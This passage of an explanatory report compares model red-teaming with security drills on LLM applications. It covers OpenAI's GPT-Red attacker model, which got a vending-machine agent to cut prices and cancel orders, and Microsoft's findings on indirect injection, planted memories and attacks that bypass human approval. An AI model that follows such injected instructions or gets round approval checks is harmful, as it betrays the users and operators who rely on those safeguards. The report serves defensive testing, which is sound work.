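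For the bookshop case, the team should withhold the review, any encoding or phrasing that got it past a filter, the assistant's hidden instructions and all customer data. It can safely publish the page test, because a fixed reply with a harmless marker shows whether a page is vulnerable but not how to make a model write an attack. It should also publish the number of attempts, the definition of success and the model version. If the flaw is in a supplier's component, the team should send the supplier the full details privately and allow time to release a fix before publishing anything.

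Detection patterns are harder to share, because attackers can read a published blocklist and learn which phrases to avoid. A team could give its exact patterns to a small group of trusted organisations and publish only the general behaviour to look for. But this secrecy only helps for a limited time. OWASP's AI Exchange advises testers to assume that attackers already know the attacks in their test set, so the shop should fix the page even if nobody outside has seen the review.

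## How these drills differ from red-teaming a model

The bookshop can repair its own chat page, but it rents its model from a supplier and can't retrain it. The supplier runs a separate exercise, model red-teaming, which tests how the model behaves apart from any particular application. Testers may use the same hostile text in both exercises, but an application can fail a drill even if its model did well in the supplier's tests.

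### The two exercises compared

| | Model red-teaming | Drill on an LLM application |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The model's replies and choices, often with simulated tools | The whole application, including its pages, database accounts, permissions and stored data |
| Attacker | Someone who types to the model or controls text that it reads | The same people, plus anyone who can reach another part of the application, for example through a forged browser request |
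| Failure | The model follows a hostile instruction or produces forbidden content | Something unauthorised happens at a sink, or the sink would have allowed it |
| Repeatability | A rate that depends on the wording, the settings and the number of attempts | A rate for steps that go through the model, but usually the same result every time when testers send a fixed input to a sink |
| Who can fix it | The model's developer, mainly through training | The application's developers, through code, permissions and settings |
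| When to retest | After a change to the model, or when new kinds of attack appear | The same, and after a change to the prompt, tools, code, permissions or data sources |

The two exercises differ most in what they count as a failure. Promptfoo lists leaks of personal data as both a model weakness and an application weakness. If an assistant's reply contains a stranger's phone number, the model may have memorised the number in training, in which case any application built on that model could reveal it. Or the application may have put the number in the prompt, perhaps because a search returned another customer's file. The application's developer can fix the search, but only the model's developer can remove a memorised number from the model.

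The other weaknesses that Promptfoo attributes to the model include hate speech, invented facts and copyright violations, which testers can find without giving the model any tools. Promptfoo classes indirect prompt injection as an application weakness because a model has no access to email on its own. But a model's developer can simulate an inbox and test for indirect injection before any customer has built an application. Sorting weaknesses by who can fix them is therefore more useful than sorting them by how the attacker's text arrives.

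Results also differ in how easy they are to reproduce. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that after a prompt produces a harmful reply, Microsoft's testers may not know how often it would do so again or why it worked, and people may disagree about whether the reply is harmful. Traditional security flaws are usually reproducible and fairly easy to explain and assess. A drill on a hybrid attack produces both kinds of result, so its report needs to state how often the prompt succeeds against the model and whether the sink is vulnerable.

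The application's developers have more reasons to retest. Discord required an evaluation for every change to the prompt or workflow of its former chatbot, Clyde, according to Promptfoo. A supplier may also update a hosted model, making the shop's results out of date even though the shop has changed nothing. A more capable model isn't necessarily safer. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the larger models in Microsoft's Phi-3 series were generally better at following instructions, which may also make them easier to jailbreak.

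Model developers increasingly test their models continuously. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours (about 80 years on a single chip) to search automatically for jailbreaks that work on many kinds of request. It said it would continue automated testing after release, and would reproduce, fix and retest any jailbreaks people reported.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI's July 2026 announcement, *GPT‑Red*, describes the largest published example of model red-teaming. GPT-Red is a language model trained to attack other models by looking for jailbreaks and direct and indirect prompt injections.

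*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) explains how OpenAI trained the model of the same name. GPT-Red played against a varied group of defending models that were learning at the same time, and it earned a reward when a valid attack worked. In the prompt injection tasks, the defenders earned a reward for both resisting the attack and completing the user's original task, because a model rewarded only for resisting could succeed by refusing to do anything. OpenAI used about as much computing power as it had for the equivalent training stage of its recent GPT-5 models.

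The settings imitated agents' work, including browsing the web, reading email and calendars, calling a developer's functions and writing code. Some attacks used images instead of text. In the indirect attacks, GPT-Red could typically change one tool result or a few files, but not the user's standing instructions. Automatic checks rejected attacks that broke these limits.

These are the main results:

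| Test | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of a public contest on indirect injection | GPT-5.1 | GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, and human testers in 13% |
| The same contest setting | GPT-5.6 | Fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded |
| The contest's original human-written attacks | GPT-5.6 | None succeeded |
| GPT-Red's direct injections | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.05% succeeded, or about 1 in 2,000 |
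| Attacks and tasks left out of training | GPT-5.6 | The model resisted more than half in every group, and 89% in the best |

The 84% is the share of scenarios in which GPT-Red found a working attack, while the 4% is a share of individual attempts, so comparing them overstates the improvement. GPT-Red's lead over human testers probably comes partly from being able to test its attacks on the target. An ordinary GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human testers when it had to write an attack without trying it out, and did much better once it could test its attacks. Wallace and colleagues also point out that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider.

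OpenAI does not release GPT-Red, but it used the model's attacks to train GPT-5.6. For one test, it trained on the weaker half of a set of attacks and evaluated on the stronger half. Resistance to one difficult class of direct injection rose from 5.2% with GPT-5.1 to 95.9% with GPT-5.6. Earlier versions of GPT-Red had contributed to training since GPT-5.2, according to the paper, or GPT-5.3, according to the announcement.

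More recently, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, then attacked it with its latest automated red-teamers. Using both avoids the main weakness of a fixed test set.

Direct injection is easier to defend against than indirect injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks on GPT-5.6 succeeded more often when they arrived through tools and outside content. Many of the worst hybrid attacks arrive this way, including the bank's malicious invoice. The 0.05% figure comes from a test of a different kind of attack, so it doesn't measure a company's exposure to these.

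GPT-Red also attacked a real application, a vending machine in OpenAI's office that an AI agent managed. The agent took customers' messages, set prices and ordered stock. GPT-Red first practised on a simulation, then got the real agent to do three things:

- cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, the lowest price allowed;
- order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50;
- cancel another customer's order.

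OpenAI disclosed the flaws and said new safeguards were being tested, but did not describe them. A drill on the application would also have tested directly whether the code behind the agent checked who requested a price change or cancellation. A minimum price for each item, enforced in code, would limit the loss even if an attacker persuaded the agent to lower a price.

### What each exercise can achieve

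The best argument for model testing is that one improvement to a model helps every application that uses it. Suppose 1,000 applications use the same model, each receives 100 hostile messages a month, and none has a check at the sink. If the model follows 4% of the messages, 4,000 attacks succeed each month. If the supplier's training reduces this rate to 1%, only 1,000 succeed, without any work by the development teams. A team that adds a complete check to its own application prevents only four attacks a month at the original rate, but no attacks on that application succeed, even if the team later switches to a weaker model.

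Training the model can also help where there is no sink to secure, such as when a false document changes an assistant's revenue calculation. The application can label or restrict its sources, but the result still depends partly on how the model weighs them.

Model testing can't find a page that displays raw HTML, a database account that can delete tables, or a missing ownership check. It also misses attacks that start outside the model, such as the forged memory write. TicketOracle lacked the same address check with all seven models, although their scores ranged from zero to ten successes out of ten.

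A model score that understates the risk for one application can overstate it for another. Wallace and colleagues note that their automated contest left out OpenAI's system-level protections, so the attacks succeeded more often than a real attacker's would. An application with good checks of its own might also block many of the attacks that would get past those protections.

Nagaraja and Bahsi criticise research that studies model threats in isolation. In their analysis of a healthcare assistant, conventional attacks and prompt attacks often passed through the same few points, such as login boundaries and the connections to tools, so one check at such a point could block several kinds of attack. They modelled possible attack paths and did not count real attacks, but their finding is still a good reason to examine the shared components first.

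### Microsoft's lessons

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018. In 2021 the team still worked mainly on application security, and it later tested more for harmful content as chatbots spread. By October 2024 it had run more than 80 operations covering over 100 products, including both models and complete applications.

One of its five published case studies involved an ordinary server flaw in an AI product that processed videos. The product used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video-processing program. An attacker could upload a specially made video to cause server-side request forgery, then potentially reach internal resources and gain further privileges. The developers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment with no access to network resources.

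The attack entered through an uploaded file and the failure was in FFmpeg, so this was not a hybrid attack, and changing the model would not have fixed it. A team that only typed prompts would have missed it. In a second example from Bullwinkel and colleagues, someone who could observe encrypted traffic from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot could infer what users were discussing. Only sending the replies more securely could fix that flaw.

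Attacks that work on a model alone may not work on a finished product, because other parts of the product may stop them. Testers who ignore ordinary parts, such as databases, input filters and cloud services, will probably miss important flaws. In one operation, a red team discovered the names of an application's internal functions, then used indirect prompt injection to make the model write a script that called them. Running the script extracted private user data. Each step depended on the one before, so separate tests of the model and the server might not have revealed the attack.

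Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend looking for both kinds of weakness, including those in the model, and describe how repeated rounds of attack and repair helped make the Phi-3 models safer. They also advise designers to assume that a model given untrusted input may produce any output at all, which is close to the NCSC's position. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams develop the fixes.

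### What Microsoft has said since

Microsoft has since focused more on agents. In November 2025, it extended its automated red-teaming tool to cover agentic systems as well as models (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) then examined failures that appear when many agents interact.

The most detailed update is Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), published in June after a year of red-teaming deployed agents. It adds seven types of failure to a list from April 2025. One is session contamination, in which information that an attacker introduces early in a session biases later decisions, although no single step looks suspicious.

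The testers bypassed human approval more consistently than any other safeguard. Sometimes people had seen so many requests that they approved them too readily. In other cases, a series of small steps added up to something nobody would have approved as a whole. In several tests, an outside input led to a serious result, such as stolen data, with no human action after the user started the agent.

Microsoft recommends writing approval messages from the actual tool call instead of the agent's description of it. The bookshop's confirmation page should therefore show the new delivery address exactly as it was passed to the code that changes it. A model red-team could test whether the assistant misdescribes the change, but only a test of the application would show whether the customer sees the real address.

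The testers also often found indirect injections that planted memories. Microsoft says model-level evaluation alone won't reveal several of the new failures, including session contamination and attacks that bypass human approval. This is plausible because such failures develop over a whole task. Microsoft describes their frequency only as "high" or "very high", so outsiders can't compare it with a model's attack success rate.

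Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, make the broader criticism that the field concentrates too much on flaws in finished models. They propose red-teaming a system at seven stages, from the first idea to its retirement. At the first stage, testers would ask whether the product needs AI at all. The bookshop might decide that an ordinary form is enough for customers to change their addresses. The assistant would then have no address-changing tool to misuse, which is safer than any defence of that tool. The paper doesn't measure whether early reviews prevent more failures, but removing an unnecessary tool usually takes less work before developers have built it.

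### Is this ordinary penetration testing?

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system, and companies have commissioned them for decades. A sceptic could say that a hybrid drill is just a penetration test of an application that includes a chatbot. The testers still look for cross-site scripting, SQL injection and missing access checks, and the developers still respond with encoding, restricted accounts and tokens.

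Much of the published evidence supports this view. An experienced penetration tester could have found the FFmpeg flaw or the SQL injection in McKinsey's Lilli without knowing anything about language models. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian also conclude that the model usually carries an attack to an existing flaw. OWASP calls tests of agents "penetration testing" and divides them into four layers. Only one concerns the model's reasoning, while the others cover tools, infrastructure and messages between agents.

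Testers have to repeat their attempts against the model because it may refuse an instruction five times and follow it on the sixth, whereas a conventional server that rejects a request will normally reject the same request again.

Indirect input makes it harder to follow the attacker's text. Penetration testers already know about stored XSS, where they can trace the stored text to the page and check how the page encodes it. But a model can rewrite the text before it reaches the page, as it did with the bank's payment references. A conventional test of the payment reference field might reasonably have found it safe.

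The argument from delayed effects is somewhat weaker, because stored XSS can also sit unnoticed for weeks. But stored XSS normally runs whenever somebody opens the affected page, whereas a planted memory may do nothing until a user asks about a related subject, so testers also have to try later requests on related subjects.

An agent can also help the person attacking it. ZwillGen's *When Red-Teaming Agentic AI, the System Can Help Red-Team Itself* (2026) compares testing agents to an end-to-end security assessment, but warns that an agent may help plan an attack on its own environment. Microsoft's testers found something similar on a smaller scale. Many of their most serious attacks depended on details of the system's design. They often got these by asking the assistant, whereas an ordinary web form doesn't explain which internal functions it can call.

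The sceptic is therefore mostly right about the sinks and the repairs, but underestimates the work needed to test the route through the model. No published study seems to have compared what a conventional penetration tester and a hybrid red team find in the same application. Until one does, it makes sense for a company that already pays for penetration tests to extend them instead of commissioning a separate exercise. The testing team would need people who understand models as well as web security, which OWASP also recommends, and extra time for repeated attempts, planted documents and later sessions.
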